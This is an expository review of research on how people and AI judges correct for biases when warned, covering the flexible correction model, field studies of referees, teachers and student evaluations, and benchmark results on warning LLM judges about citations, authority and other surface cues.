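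Schwarz and Bless assume that people judge something by building a temporary picture of it, and a standard to compare it with, from whatever comes to mind. Including the context in the picture causes assimilation, a shift in the judgment toward the context. Excluding it can cause contrast, a shift away from the context, either because the picture has lost a good or bad feature or because the excluded context becomes part of the standard. People include the context by default and exclude it only when something prompts them to, such as noticing that it came to mind only because of an earlier question.

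Their best-known experiment used Richard von Weizsäcker, then the widely respected president of West Germany. He was a Christian Democrat, but his office kept him out of party politics. People who were asked neither question about him rated Christian Democrat politicians at 5.2 on an 11-point scale. The rating was 6.5 among people who first answered a question about which party he belonged to, and 3.4 among those who first answered one about which office set him apart from party politics. Ratings of the rival Social Democrats stayed between 6.2 and 6.3 throughout, so the questions had only changed whether people included Weizsäcker in their picture of his party, not their general standard for politicians.

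In this experiment, asking about the president's office was enough to move judgments away from him, without anyone needing to suspect a bias. Contrast alone is therefore poor evidence that someone has tried to correct a judgment, as Petty and Wegener also concluded from their own experiments.

Wilson and Brekke use the term mental contamination for unwanted judgments that result from mental processes people are unaware of or cannot control. Their account is close to the flexible correction model, and Vaughn and Weary group the two together because in both, people correct according to their theories of bias. Wilson and Brekke put more emphasis on how rarely people have any sign that a judgment is contaminated. In their 1994 review, excerpted by Econlib (2010), they call the effects of forewarning "seemingly contradictory" because awareness removed the bias in some studies, while in others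 people adjusted too little. Both outcomes can occur if the result depends on each person's belief about the bias.

### Which results separate them

Corrections towards the context are the most obvious problem for theories that treat correction as removing something from a judgment. Chien, Wegener and colleagues (2014) note in *The Flexible Correction Model* that psychologists designed these "subtraction" theories to explain how people deal with assimilation, the typical bias in early experiments. The flexible correction model explains corrections for contrast just as easily, because a person's naive theory can be about a bias in either direction.

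Schwarz and Bless have a possible reply. In a later chapter, *Mental Construal Processes* (2007), they point out that people can also exclude an item from the standard of comparison. Someone who stops using Hawaii as the standard for good weather will rate Indianapolis higher, which moves the rating towards the context without any theory of bias. They add that this possibility "awaits systematic investigation", but it means the holiday-spot result alone does not settle whether people correct using a theory of their bias.

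The subtraction accounts have more trouble explaining why people with opposite theories correct differently. If correcting means leaving Hawaii out, everyone who does so when judging the same place should shift in the same direction. But in Wegener and Petty's 1995 results and the noise data, the direction or size of the correction varied with what each person believed. This is the best evidence for the flexible correction model over set-reset and inclusion-exclusion, but it does not favour the model over Wilson and Brekke's account, which makes the same prediction.

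The reversal in the 1998 experiments does not rule out a subtraction theory, even if the speaker's likability had no influence to subtract. An attentive reader who was pleased by a strong argument might have mistaken some of that pleasure for liking the speaker and discarded it, which would lower ratings for the likable speaker. Martin's model allows for this kind of mistake.

The accounts can be compatible. *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast* (Strack, Schwarz and colleagues, 1993) describes two ways to correct a judgment. People can judge again without the suspect information if they have enough other information. Otherwise, they can adjust their answer to offset the presumed effect, which requires an idea of its direction and strength. By 2007, Schwarz and Bless also accepted that people with no other information to use may simply adjust to compensate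 for a bias they perceive.

Strack and colleagues drew this distinction to explain an experiment in which 83 students did a listening task that included words meaning either "helpful" or "dishonourable". The students then heard about Thomas, who gives a struggling friend the questions for an exam, and rated how likable he was on a nine-point scale. Without a reminder of the listening task, they liked him more after the positive words (6.10) than after the negative ones (4.95). When a few questions reminded them of the task, they liked him less after the positive words (5.60) than after the negative ones (6.95). Strack and colleagues had not predicted this reversal, and they suggest that the students overcompensated.

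The students also described Thomas in their own words, and in these descriptions the reminder removed the effect of the earlier words without reversing it. Independent raters scored the descriptions at 2.55 on a five-point scale after positive words and 2.57 after negative ones. The students may have adjusted their numbers by a guess about the bias, while their actual impression of Thomas was simply no longer biased. Petty and Wegener's Experiment 3 counts against the idea that corrections in general change only what people say, but it used a different task.

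In this experiment, as in the 1998 studies, people corrected more for a negative influence than for a positive one. The reminder raised Thomas's rating by 2.00 points after negative words and lowered it by only 0.50 after positive ones. Strack and colleagues report the same asymmetry in a simulated trial, where jurors corrected more for discredited evidence of guilt than of innocence. They propose that people expect to think well of others by default, and so believe that negative information has influenced them more. If so, the flexible correction model predicts the asymmetry, because the size of the correction depends on the size of the believed bias. Petty and colleagues mention a second possibility, that people are more motivated to be fair to someone they dislike.

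### Objections

The participants may only have been trying to please the experimenter. A student told not to let feelings about the speaker affect the ratings can easily guess that a low rating for an unpleasant speaker will look bad. People do respond to what a questioner seems to want. In a German survey that Schwarz and Bless describe, happiness with marriage correlated at 0.67 with happiness with life in general when the marriage question came first. The correlation fell to 0.18 when a joint introduction made the two questions seem part of the same conversation, apparently because people took the general question to be about everything except their marriage.

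This objection is stronger against the 1998 experiments, which named the speaker as the source of bias, than against the 1993 ones. The instruction in the holiday-spot task did not specify which way to adjust, and the subtler cues in Experiment 4 produced the same corrections. Even someone who only wants to look fair needs a theory of the bias to decide which way to adjust. The objection therefore casts doubt on whether people's private opinions changed, but much less on whether their naive theories guided their answers.

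Researchers measure the theories by asking people about them, although people are often wrong about the causes of their own judgments. The model can hold even if the stated theories are wrong, as long as they predict how people will correct. In the noise data they did, even though the students had stated them earlier in what seemed to be a separate study. But such data cannot show that the theories caused the corrections. Students who blamed noise for bad reactions may have differed from the others in another way, such as being more willing in general to make allowances for speakers. To rule that out, a researcher would have to give people different theories at random and see whether their corrections matched those theories.

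The small samples are the most serious weakness, particularly in Study 2. With seven students per condition, a few unusual people could produce or conceal a reversal. Estimating the gap among attentive readers to within two points either way would take about 35 students per condition, if their opinions varied as much as they did in 1998. The range of tasks makes the results somewhat more credible, since ratings of weather, exam policies and noisy recordings all moved as the model predicts. But the same people often ran the experiments, and almost all the participants were American undergraduates.

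Vaughn and Weary provide a partial replication with a larger sample, also at Ohio State. They gave 195 students the task with tropical holiday spots and Midwestern weather, and asked some of them to adjust their ratings if they felt something might have an unwanted influence. Another 49 students rated the weather without thinking about the tropics first. The mild warning led to corrections mainly among students who often doubt their understanding of why things happen, and made little difference among students with average levels of doubt. The more doubtful students corrected in the direction that the common theory implies and did not overcorrect. Vaughn and Weary could not tell whether these students had judged the bias well or had just been cautious.

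The wording of that warning came from *The smell of bias* (Stapel, Martin and Schwarz, 1998), which reported that a blunt warning always led people to correct, while a mild one led them to correct only when the source of bias was obvious. Diederik Stapel, its lead author, later admitted to fabricating data in many of his studies, so Vaughn and Weary's result is safer to rely on.

The rival models also have a replication problem. Much of the evidence for them comes from priming experiments, in which words from one task influence how participants judge a person in the next. For *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer* (McCarthy and colleagues, 2018), many laboratories repeated a classic priming experiment under a protocol fixed in advance. Participants saw either mostly hostile or mostly non-hostile sentences and then judged a character in a story. The hostile sentences made the character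 seem more hostile by only 0.08 scale points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.16. McCarthy and colleagues conclude that current methods do not produce an effect large enough to detect routinely.

This matters more for Strack's and Martin's experiments than for those with speakers or holiday spots, which did not depend on words from an unrelated task influencing people. It also makes the size of the reversal Strack and colleagues reported harder to interpret. If priming barely influences people, students who adjusted their view of Thomas by a point or two were correcting for a bias far larger than the one they had.

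## When warnings help people, do nothing or overshoot

Warnings about bias have had very different results in people. Wilson and Brekke's 1994 review includes successes and undercorrections, and the passage that Econlib reprints also mentions studies in which people adjusted too much or not at all. A warning may tell people the source, direction and size of a bias, or leave them to guess. Later researchers have varied how much they tell people, often with far larger samples than the original experiments. Some have tested warnings on teachers, students and referees making real decisions.

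### Naming the source of the bias

*A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment* (Roy, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail a task used in many of the largest studies. Participants choose members for a fictional honour society by accepting or rejecting 64 applicants. Each application includes two grade averages, an interview score, a rating of the recommendation letters and a photograph, which should not affect the decision. Half the applicants are slightly better qualified than the rest, and half of each group are physically attractive, so attractiveness is unrelated to qualifications. Most groups of participants hold attractive applicants to a slightly lower standard.

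*The Impact of Awareness on Reducing Social Bias in Behavior* (Axt, 2017) first tested four established ways of reducing social bias in judging applicants, and all four worked. Each told participants that the applicants differed in some irrelevant social respect and asked them to be fair. When Axt tested these separately, pointing out the irrelevant difference reduced the bias, but asking for fairness did not. The original four methods also worked only when they drew attention to that difference.

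Axt, Casola and Nosek (2019) followed this up in *Reducing Social Judgment Biases May Require Identifying the Potential Source of Bias*. They ran seven studies with more than 7,000 participants and registered their plans in advance. The applicants now differed in two irrelevant ways: their looks and whether they belonged to the participant's social group. Asking participants to avoid one of these biases reduced it slightly but reliably (*r* = 0.095) and barely changed the other (*r* = 0.006). Two vaguer warnings, one against many possible biases and one against bias in general, did not consistently help.

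A correlation of 0.095, or a shift of about 0.19 standard deviations, is small, but so is the bias itself. In Roy and colleagues' first two studies, participants who received no intervention held less attractive applicants to a higher standard, by an average of 0.10 and 0.12 on the task's scale, with a standard deviation of about 0.42. A shift of 0.19 standard deviations would be 0.08 on that scale, or between two-thirds and four-fifths of the average bias. The comparison is rough because the samples differed, but it suggests that naming the bias can remove most of it without reversing it.

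That is true only of the average. If scores in the first study followed a bell curve, about 40% of the participants who received no intervention leaned towards the less attractive applicants. Each person made only 64 decisions, so much of this spread must be chance, but some participants probably had no bias to correct. An average reduction cannot show whether the warning pushed those people into a new bias.

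People gained little from general advice in Roy and colleagues' contest. Researchers submitted 30 interventions, each lasting less than seven minutes, and the rules barred any mention of physical attractiveness. Seven of the entries taught participants how judgments can be biased or gave general strategies for staying objective. The table compares the average of these seven, weighted by number of participants, with three other conditions in the first study, which had 11,196 participants.

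| Intervention | Participants | Correct decisions | Bias towards attractive applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 66.5% | 0.10 |
| Seven general lessons about bias | 2,843 | 67.2% | 0.07 |
| A common instruction to jurors | 445 | 67.2% | 0.07 |
| A simple rule for choosing applicants | 441 | 79.5% | 0.04 |

The drop from 0.10 to 0.07 after the general lessons could easily be due to chance. The rule did much better, and did so again when Roy and colleagues repeated the test with paid participants. None of the 30 interventions pushed the average bias below zero in either study, so vague advice usually left the bias much as it was rather than reversing it.

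*The smell of bias*, by Stapel, Martin and Schwarz, suggests otherwise. Neither warning in its three studies, with 333 students in all, named a source of bias. The blunt one still led people to correct, even when the source was hard to spot. If that result were sound, a firm but vague warning would be risky, because people would correct without a clear idea of what was wrong. But the paper is weak evidence because Stapel has admitted to fabrications in other work, and the seven studies by Axt and colleagues had more than 20 times as many participants.

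A general warning may not help even when the source of the bias is obvious. Nobody in the honour society task could miss the photographs, yet general warnings did little, perhaps because people can see a photograph without suspecting that it influences them. Axt, Yang and Deshpande (2022) note in *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* that participants who say they did not use an applicant's looks or social group still show a bias on average.

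People are also bad at predicting what would remove the bias. Axt, Yang and Deshpande told 902 people that an attractive applicant was about 9% more likely to get in than an equally qualified, less attractive one, then asked which of six remedies would reduce this advantage. Most people in each sample (61% to 80%) expected committing to objective criteria in advance to work, more than any other remedy. The researchers tested all six on another 6,292 people, and two worked. Fewer than 1% of the forecasters had picked the right combination, compared with the 1.6% expected from flipping a coin for each remedy. These were beliefs about remedies rather than about the bias itself, but they give little reason to trust people's intuitions about correcting their own judgments.

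### Disregarding evidence: knowing the source but not the size

A judge who tells jurors to disregard a piece of evidence identifies the source of bias. The direction is usually clear too. An inadmissible confession, for example, makes the defendant look guilty. But the jurors still have to guess how much it has swayed them. Wegener and colleagues apply the flexible correction model here, citing support for it from outside the courtroom. On their account, jurors who overestimate the confession's influence will treat the defendant more leniently than if they had never heard it, while those who think the confession is true may see no reason to correct for it.

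Real instructions may also backfire. Jacqueline Chen and Teneille Brown, who entered the juror instruction in Roy and colleagues' contest, cite a review from 2000 for the claim that most such instructions make jurors rely more on the evidence they should ignore. The confession then hurts the defendant more, whereas with overcorrection it would help the defendant. Chen and Brown's own entry differed slightly because it did not name the source of the bias. It asked participants to review a common jury instruction before they judged the applicants, and it had no detectable effect on bias or accuracy.

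People can overcorrect when they have to discard information they have already received. *Overcorrection*, a 2004 article in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, describes an experiment with two job candidates. One had two positive recommendation letters. The other had the same support plus a negative letter, which later turned out to be irrelevant. Without that letter the two candidates were equal, but participants rated the second one higher. They seem to have raised their rating of that candidate by more than the negative letter had lowered it.

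This fits the model well, because participants knew which letter to ignore and which way it had biased them, and could misjudge only by how much. But they may instead have overcorrected because the hostile letter made the two good ones look warmer by contrast, or because they felt sorry for a candidate who was nearly the victim of a mistake. In the experiment about Thomas, people corrected much more for negative influences than for positive ones, so a glowing letter that turned out to be irrelevant might not produce an equal overcorrection downwards.

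Courts constantly hear evidence that the other side later refutes, so *Overcorrection* treats this as a general problem for trials. It argues that the law already has effective ways to prevent these distortions or limit their effects, and that the risk of overcorrection explains several features of how courts establish facts.

### Giving the direction and size

Some warnings leave people much less to guess. *Reducing discrimination in the field* (Boring and Philippe, 2021) tested two emails at a French university. Earlier research there had found that students, especially men, rated female teachers too low. The university had seven campuses in different cities and 1,570 first-year students, who had to rate their teachers online. About a week into the three-week rating period, the university's gender equality officer emailed half the students on five of the campuses. Students on the other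 two campuses received no email.

On three campuses, the email asked students not to let a teacher's gender, age or ethnicity influence their ratings. On the other two, it also gave the earlier findings, so students learned the source, direction and approximate size of the bias. In those findings, among students with typical grades, a female teacher had a 30% chance of an "excellent" rating from students of either sex, while a male teacher had a 33% chance from female students and a 42% chance from male students.

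The informative email raised female teachers' scores by about 0.30 points on a four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.52) and had no detectable effect on male teachers' scores. The plain request did not significantly change scores for either group. On the campuses with the informative email, men's average lead over women shrank from 0.19 to 0.10, so the students as a group did not overcorrect. The effect persisted the following semester, when the students were rating mostly different teachers.

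The experiment does not cleanly show that information works and a plain request does not. Boring and Philippe acknowledge that the campuses that received the plain request had no clear gender gap beforehand, so their students may have had little to correct. Students who didn't receive the informative email but studied alongside those who did also gave women higher scores, apparently because the email started so many conversations. Some of the effect may therefore come from discussion rather than from the email's figures. Because the effect spread between students, the experiment amounts to a comparison of seven campuses rather than 1,570 students.

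In another trial, a warning raised ratings even though it didn't state the size of the bias. In *Mitigating gender bias in student evaluations of teaching* (2019), researchers randomly gave some students in four large classes an evaluation form with added wording about bias. According to Pacific Standard's *How to Combat Gender Bias in Teacher Evaluations*, the note told students that women and instructors of colour receive systematically lower ratings than white men, and asked them to resist stereotypes. Ratings of the female instructors rose by as much as half a point on a five-point scale, while those of the male instructors did not change significantly.

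Half a point is a large effect, but it is not clear that it made the ratings fairer. Judging that would require knowing how much bias had lowered these instructors' ratings, and only two of the four were women. A half-point rise would overcorrect a penalty of 0.2 points and slightly undercorrect one of 0.6.

In professional basketball, researchers had measured the bias before the warning. A study that made the front page of the *New York Times* in May 2007 had found that referees in the National Basketball Association (NBA) called more fouls on players of another race. In *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, Pope, Price and Wolfers (2014) compared the seasons before and after the publicity, measuring how many more fouls a player received per 48 minutes when all the referees were of another race than when all were of his own.

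| Seasons starting in | Extra fouls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2002 (the original study) | 0.182 | 0.062 |
| 2003–2006 (before the publicity) | 0.230 | 0.093 |
| 2007–2010 (after the publicity) | −0.0002 | 0.089 |

The bias had been about 4% of a typical player's fouls, and after the publicity it was almost exactly zero. Pope and colleagues looked for other explanations. The referees who left had been no more biased than those who stayed, and the league had not started using more racially mixed crews. League administrators denied discussing the study with the referees or changing their training or incentives. The referees therefore plausibly changed their own behaviour, but there was no comparison league without the publicity. Boring and Philippe point out that the players had heard the news too and may have played differently.

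The estimate of almost exactly zero bias is also imprecise. The standard errors allow for a remaining bias of about 0.17 fouls in either direction, and the drop from 0.230 is significant only at the 10% level. Time reported that the NBA did not accept the original finding. The episode is encouraging evidence that experts under pressure can correct a bias once they know about it, but the evidence is weaker than the article's title suggests.

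### What happens to people without the bias

If people correct for the bias they believe they have, a warning should also change the judgments of people who have none. Averages like the one for the referees can hide this, because a league-wide bias of zero could mean that every referee became fair, or that some overcorrected while others did not change. Pope and colleagues estimated each referee's bias and used the estimates to compare referees who left or joined with the rest, but they did not use them to check whether the least biased referees now leaned the other way.

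Boring and Philippe's students provide a more direct test. Before the informative email, male students rated men 0.35 points above women, while female students rated them only 0.08 points higher. Afterwards the gap was 0.12 among male students and 0.11 among female students, so female students, who had shown little bias, did not start favouring women. The email may have helped by saying that the problem lay mainly with male students, which gave female students a reason not to adjust. But the estimated effects (0.44 points for male students and 0.14 for female students) were too imprecise to differ significantly, so some female students may have shifted as well.

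A study of Italian schoolteachers gives the clearest sign of misdirected correction outside the psychology laboratory. *Revealing Stereotypes*, by Alesina, Carlana and colleagues, measured teachers' associations with an Implicit Association Test (IAT), which times how quickly people sort names and adjectives. A teacher gets a positive score for sorting more slowly when immigrant names share a side of the screen with words like "smart" than with words like "lazy". Zero means no stereotype against immigrants, and a score above 0.35 counts as moderate to severe.

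In their online experiment, 179 teachers from 74 schools took the test and then received a general message about implicit bias in society and the harm it can do to pupils. Some also learned their own scores. Three weeks later, each teacher marked ten short tests that the researchers had randomly labelled with native or immigrant names. Because the researchers knew the quality of each answer, they could see whether a name alone changed the mark.

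Among teachers who received only the general message, those with an IAT score of zero gave work under immigrant names 0.42 points more than work of equal quality under native names. This advantage shrank as measured bias against immigrants rose, and it disappeared at a score of about 1. Teachers with higher scores marked immigrants down. One would expect this pattern if all the teachers had made a similar correction regardless of their initial bias.

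Two gaps in the design weaken this conclusion. Every teacher received the general message, so the teachers with low scores might have favoured immigrant names without it. Few teachers had a score near zero. The average was 0.70, and about 80% scored above 0.35, so the figure of 0.42 comes from a line fitted mostly to teachers with stronger stereotypes. At the average score, the same line implies an advantage of only 0.12 points. The lack of an unwarned comparison group also limits the claim that teachers with strong stereotypes do not react to a general message, because the study did not measure how such teachers mark without one.

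### Feedback on one's own bias

The same experiment suggests that personal feedback can prevent misdirected correction. Teachers with a score of zero who learned their result gave immigrant names 0.16 points less than native names, a gap that chance could easily explain. Learning that they had no measurable stereotype lowered their relative marks for immigrants by 0.58 points, compared with similar teachers who had heard only the general message. Teachers who learned that they had strong stereotypes became more generous to immigrants. These opposite effects roughly cancelled out, so on average personal feedback was no better for immigrant pupils than the general message alone.

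The feedback had the most effect on teachers it surprised. Before seeing their results, the teachers guessed them, and 81% underestimated how strong their stereotypes were. It was mainly this group that raised immigrants' marks after seeing the results. The flexible correction model predicts this, since feedback that matches a person's existing belief gives them no reason to change their correction. However, Alesina and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of surprise from that of stereotype strength, because nearly all the teachers with strong stereotypes had underestimated them.

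An earlier experiment by the same team took place in real classrooms, with 533 teachers in 65 schools who could ask to see their IAT results. At half the schools, chosen at random, the results arrived just before teachers set their January grades, and at the other half just after. Early feedback narrowed the grade gap between native and immigrant pupils by 0.35 points on a scale from 3 to 10. Immigrants' grades rose by about 0.20, and native pupils' grades fell by about 0.15.

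This may have been an overcorrection. In the same schools, immigrant pupils had been receiving end-of-year grades 0.10 to 0.14 points below those of native pupils with the same results on an anonymously marked test. At face value, the teachers corrected for two or three times the bias. Alesina and colleagues warn against this comparison because teachers are far more willing to fail pupils in January than in June, so the January penalty for immigrants may have been larger. They converted the January effect into end-of-year terms and got 0.23, which is still well above 0.14. But there is no anonymous test in January, so nobody knows how large the bias was when the teachers corrected for it. The result is compatible with either an exact correction or an overcorrection.

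Immigrant pupils also score lower on average on the anonymous tests, perhaps partly because of language barriers and lower family incomes. A marker who gives both groups the same average grade may therefore be unfair. When a cue such as immigrant status partly tracks quality, a narrower gap in grades is not a reliable sign of fairness.

Another limitation was that the feedback covered teachers' associations, not the grades they gave. IAT scores are noisy, and scores on the two versions these teachers took, one with male names and one with female names, correlated at only 0.28. A teacher can also associate immigrants with negative words and still mark their work fairly. Alesina and colleagues accept that such a teacher might react to the feedback by favouring immigrants, and call for more research on this. Feedback on marks would avoid the problem, but it would require a reliable measure of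 the quality of each pupil's work.

None of these studies gave people a second round of feedback after they had corrected, so anyone who overcorrected would not have found out. The referees learned about past foul calls, the students about earlier students' ratings and the teachers about their own IAT scores. According to the model, repeated feedback on people's actual judgments should help them adjust their estimates of their bias, but these experiments did not test this.

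### How firm the conditions are

The best-supported condition for a warning to help is that it names the particular bias. The evidence includes thousands of participants, plans registered in advance and a comparison with a second bias that the warning did not mention. However, most of it comes from one laboratory task. The 2019 teaching trial also shows that a broader note about bias against women and instructors of colour can change ratings.

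The case for telling people the direction and size of the bias is reasonable but less secure. It makes sense in theory, and both the French students and the referees moved towards fairness without overshooting on average. But in the French study the informative email went to the campuses with the larger gap, and the referees had no comparison group. The withdrawn letter suggests that people can overcorrect when they have to guess the size, but it doesn't show that telling them would have prevented this.

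The least settled question is whether warnings distort the judgment of people without the bias. The results for the Italian teachers suggest that they can, but the results for the female students in France suggest that they don't always. The evidence that personal feedback prevents the distortion comes from the same 179 teachers. Alesina and colleagues had wanted a third group that received no message, which would have shown how teachers with low scores mark without a warning, but they could not recruit enough teachers during the pandemic.

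## What happens when AI judges are warned about surface cues

The best case for warning an AI judge comes from Yin and colleagues (October 2026). They tested three judges on about 500 items for each of seven biases, first with a standard prompt and then with a warning about that bias added. The biases concerned authority, formatting, length, position, confident wording, positive tone and whichever answer most people supposedly prefer. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts before and after the warning. For position, it shows how often the verdict stayed the same when the two answers swapped places.

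| Bias | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 78.8 → 90.6 | 71.2 → 82.8 | 51.0 → 74.8 |
| Confident wording | 99.0 → 99.0 | 92.4 → 96.0 | 92.8 → 96.4 |
| Formatting | 97.6 → 96.8 | 95.2 → 94.6 | 91.2 → 90.8 |
| Length | 94.0 → 95.2 | 95.0 → 94.4 | 76.4 → 75.4 |
| Majority opinion | 95.4 → 96.8 | 88.4 → 89.0 | 90.2 → 95.8 |
| Positive tone | 86.4 → 90.8 | 86.2 → 86.0 | 78.9 → 81.2 |
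| Position (consistency) | 87.4 → 85.6 | 80.0 → 83.9 | 83.7 → 86.4 |

The warnings raised the score in 13 of the 21 cases, lowered it in seven and left one unchanged. Most of the benefit came from the authority warning, which added 16 points on average. The other six warnings added little more than one point on average.

### Where the cue falls in each set of items

The authority, confidence and formatting sets are one-sided, as described earlier, so they cannot show overcorrection. The language model that added the cues to the wrong answers also made the right answers plainer or more hesitant. In one authority item, the right answer ends with "not totally sure though". The authority warning includes an instruction not to penalise an answer for "lacking citations or sounding unsure", which helps the right answer every time.

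The size of the original bias is also unknown, because no judge evaluated the same answers without the cue. Gemma scored 51% on the authority items, which is about chance. The fake citations may have lowered its score, but so may the hesitant tone of the right answers or the difficulty of the questions.

For length, majority opinion and tone, Yin and colleagues reuse items from earlier work and do not say whether the cue ever favours the right answer. The position score measures only consistency, so it cannot show whether a judge has switched from favouring the first answer to favouring the second. Claude's consistency fell by 1.8 points after it was warned to reconsider the second answer. This could be a slight overcorrection, but the drop amounts to only nine items.

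With the warning, all three judges' formatting scores fell by two to four items. The well-formatted answer was always wrong, so these few verdicts moved towards the cue, the opposite of overcorrection. The drops are probably noise, since two of the paper's tables report the same procedure for Claude on position and their scores differ by four items. Gemma's result on length is more disappointing, because it was wrong on nearly a quarter of those items and the warning did not help at all.

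The comparison may understate the effect of a warning, because the standard prompt already told the judges to "avoid any potential bias". So Yin and colleagues were comparing a specific warning with a general one, as Axt and colleagues did with people choosing members for an honour society. In both studies, naming the bias could help where a general request had not removed it.

### Asking the judge to review its verdict

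Yin and colleagues also tested a second pass, in which the judge gave a verdict under the standard prompt, analysed that verdict for a named bias, and then gave a new verdict. This raised the score in 20 of the 21 cases. The exception was gpt-oss-120b on position bias, where consistency fell from 80.0% to 78.2%. Excluding authority bias, the average gain was 3.6 points, nearly three times the gain from a warning. Gemma's score on the length items, which the warning had not improved, rose from 76.4% to 91.6%.

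On the authority items, the warning did better than the review with all three judges. Claude got 106 of these items wrong under the standard prompt. The warning corrected 62 of them and the review only 28. One reason may be that the review prompt let the judge find bias only on "clear, specific evidence", which guards against needless corrections but also leaves some errors uncorrected.

One of the uncorrected verdicts was on a question about what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism had confirmed. The supposedly wrong answer was that the paper documented a link with vaccination. In its review, Claude noted that the paper was fraudulent and retracted, but concluded that this answer addressed the question more directly and that choosing it showed no authority bias. Yin and colleagues count this as a failure, which is debatable because the question assumes that the paper confirmed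 a link.

Naming the bias made the review more effective on length and authority. With Claude, a review for "any systematic bias" raised the length score by 0.8 points, while one that named length bias raised it by 4.6. The gains on authority were 2.0 points for the general review and 5.6 for the specific one. The general review did just as well on position and tone, so Yin and colleagues are right that it can help when nobody knows which bias to expect.

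Claude's reviews hardly changed when the prompt attributed the verdict to another model, so a preference for its own earlier answer does not explain the uncorrected errors. Feedback from a separate small model trained to detect bias was less reliable. It made all three judges less consistent on position, with Gemma's consistency falling from 83.7% to 60.4%.

### Five levels of warning about citations

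*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, published in September 2026, gives a much fuller picture of one kind of warning. Its benchmark, TraceJudgeBench, tests whether judges can disregard the look of a well-sourced answer without disregarding the quality of its support. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash took nearly all the tests, and two smaller open models took the main ones. The warnings came in increasing strengths:

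| Prompt | Instruction to the judge |
|---|---|
| No warning | Choose the better answer, or a tie if they are equally good |
| Mild warning | Do not prefer an answer merely because it looks cited or sourced |
| Ignore display | Ignore citations, source labels, length and polish unless they affect correctness or add necessary information |
| Correctness first | Judge correctness, then separate equally correct answers by how complete and specific their support is, giving no credit for display |
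| Tie required | Call a tie if both answers reach the same correct conclusion, even if one has fuller support |

The judges compared several kinds of answer pairs. In the equal pairs, one answer repeats the other and adds a block of citations to the same evidence, so the right verdict is a tie. In the moderate-gap pairs, both answers are right, but the one with citations skips a step. For example, both say that descendants of the Black Seminoles settled in Coahuila, Mexico, but only the answer without citations includes the fact that connects the people in Coahuila with the Black Seminoles. In the correctness conflicts, one answer is wrong.

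Without a warning, the judges often preferred the cited answer in equal pairs built from general-knowledge questions. GPT-5.5 picked it 86% of the time, Claude 51% and DeepSeek 47%, and nearly all the other verdicts were ties. With a strict warning in the prompt, every verdict was a tie, which is the correct verdict for equal pairs.

The drawback is the resolution loss described earlier, which appears in the moderate-gap pairs. The table also includes the milder prompts and the two smaller judges. Its figures are the percentage of verdicts that favored the better, plain answer.

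| Judge | No warning | Mild warning | Ignore display | Correctness first | Tie required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 91.0 | 71.5 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5 | 96.5 | 82.5 | 79.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 97.5 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 25.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 43.0 | 52.0 |

The collapse in the last column is expected. The prompt instructs the judge to declare a tie when two correct answers differ only in how detailed their support is, and the answers in these pairs differ in that way. GPT-5.5 scored lowest because it followed this instruction most closely. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* treats the prompt as a stress test and does not recommend it.

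The correctness-first column is more worrying. That prompt tells the judge to choose between equally correct answers by how complete their support is, yet Claude still called a tie in more than a quarter of cases and Gemma in more than half. These ties had little to do with how close the answers were. Claude called a tie on 42 of the 100 pairs in at least one order, but the human annotators had called a tie on only about five of those 42. Picking 42 pairs at random would have matched about four of the annotators' ties.

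Even the prompt to ignore display, which reads like ordinary good advice, lowered DeepSeek's score by 17 points and Claude's by nine. The warnings had nothing to fix in these pairs. Citations won GPT-5.5's vote in most equal pairs, but they had never made the better answer lose in a moderate-gap pair.

The losses depend on the material as well as the wording. A second set had 50 pairs of financial calculations in which the cited answer skipped an arithmetic step. Under the correctness-first prompt, Claude picked the better answer 94% of the time, almost eliminating its earlier loss, while DeepSeek fell to 46%. Rewording two of the prompts without changing their meaning made little difference to Claude. But when a new version of the prompt required a tie whenever the final answers matched, Claude called a tie every time. A developer writing such a prompt should say whether better reasoning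 can break a tie.

According to the paper, the judges still caught clear errors at least 93% of the time. The detailed figures come from the two-step procedure described below, in cases where the plain answer was correct and the cited one was wrong. They support the claim that judges can ignore citations and still catch obvious mistakes. But they don't show how often a judge given a strict warning would reject a correct answer because it had citations.

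### Whether plain answers started to win

The direct test of overcorrection is how often plain answers beat equally good answers with citations. Under the strict prompt, plain answers won none of the equal pairs described above and at most 0.2% of a more natural set in which people had found most pairs equivalent. Since the strict prompt called for a tie on equal pairs, this mainly shows that the judges followed that instruction.

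The correctness-first prompt is a better test because it lets the judge name a winner. In one experiment, three judges compared plain and cited versions of answers to 200 questions, with each pair shown in both orders. Without a warning, GPT-5.5 preferred the cited version in 371 of 400 verdicts and the plain version in none. Under the correctness-first prompt, it preferred the cited version twice, and none of the three judges ever preferred the plain one. This is good evidence that the prompt did not create a large bias against citations, but a slight one could have gone unnoticed because the judges were allowed to call a tie.

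The mild warning produced something closer to a reversal in the test on nearly equal pairs, which people usually judged to be ties although the plain answer is slightly more specific. The paper reports the percentages of cited wins and ties, and subtracting both from 100 gives the plain wins. Each cell below shows the percentage of verdicts for the cited answer, then for the plain one.

| Prompt | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
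|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 50.5 / 17.3 | 10.0 / 38.5 | 24.5 / 5.5 |
| Mild warning | 0.0 / 21.5 | 0.0 / 19.5 | 0.0 / 2.5 |
| Ignore display | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.0 / 7.0 | 0.0 / 2.0 |
| Correctness first | 0.0 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 1.5 | 0.0 / 1.0 |
| Tie required | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.5 |

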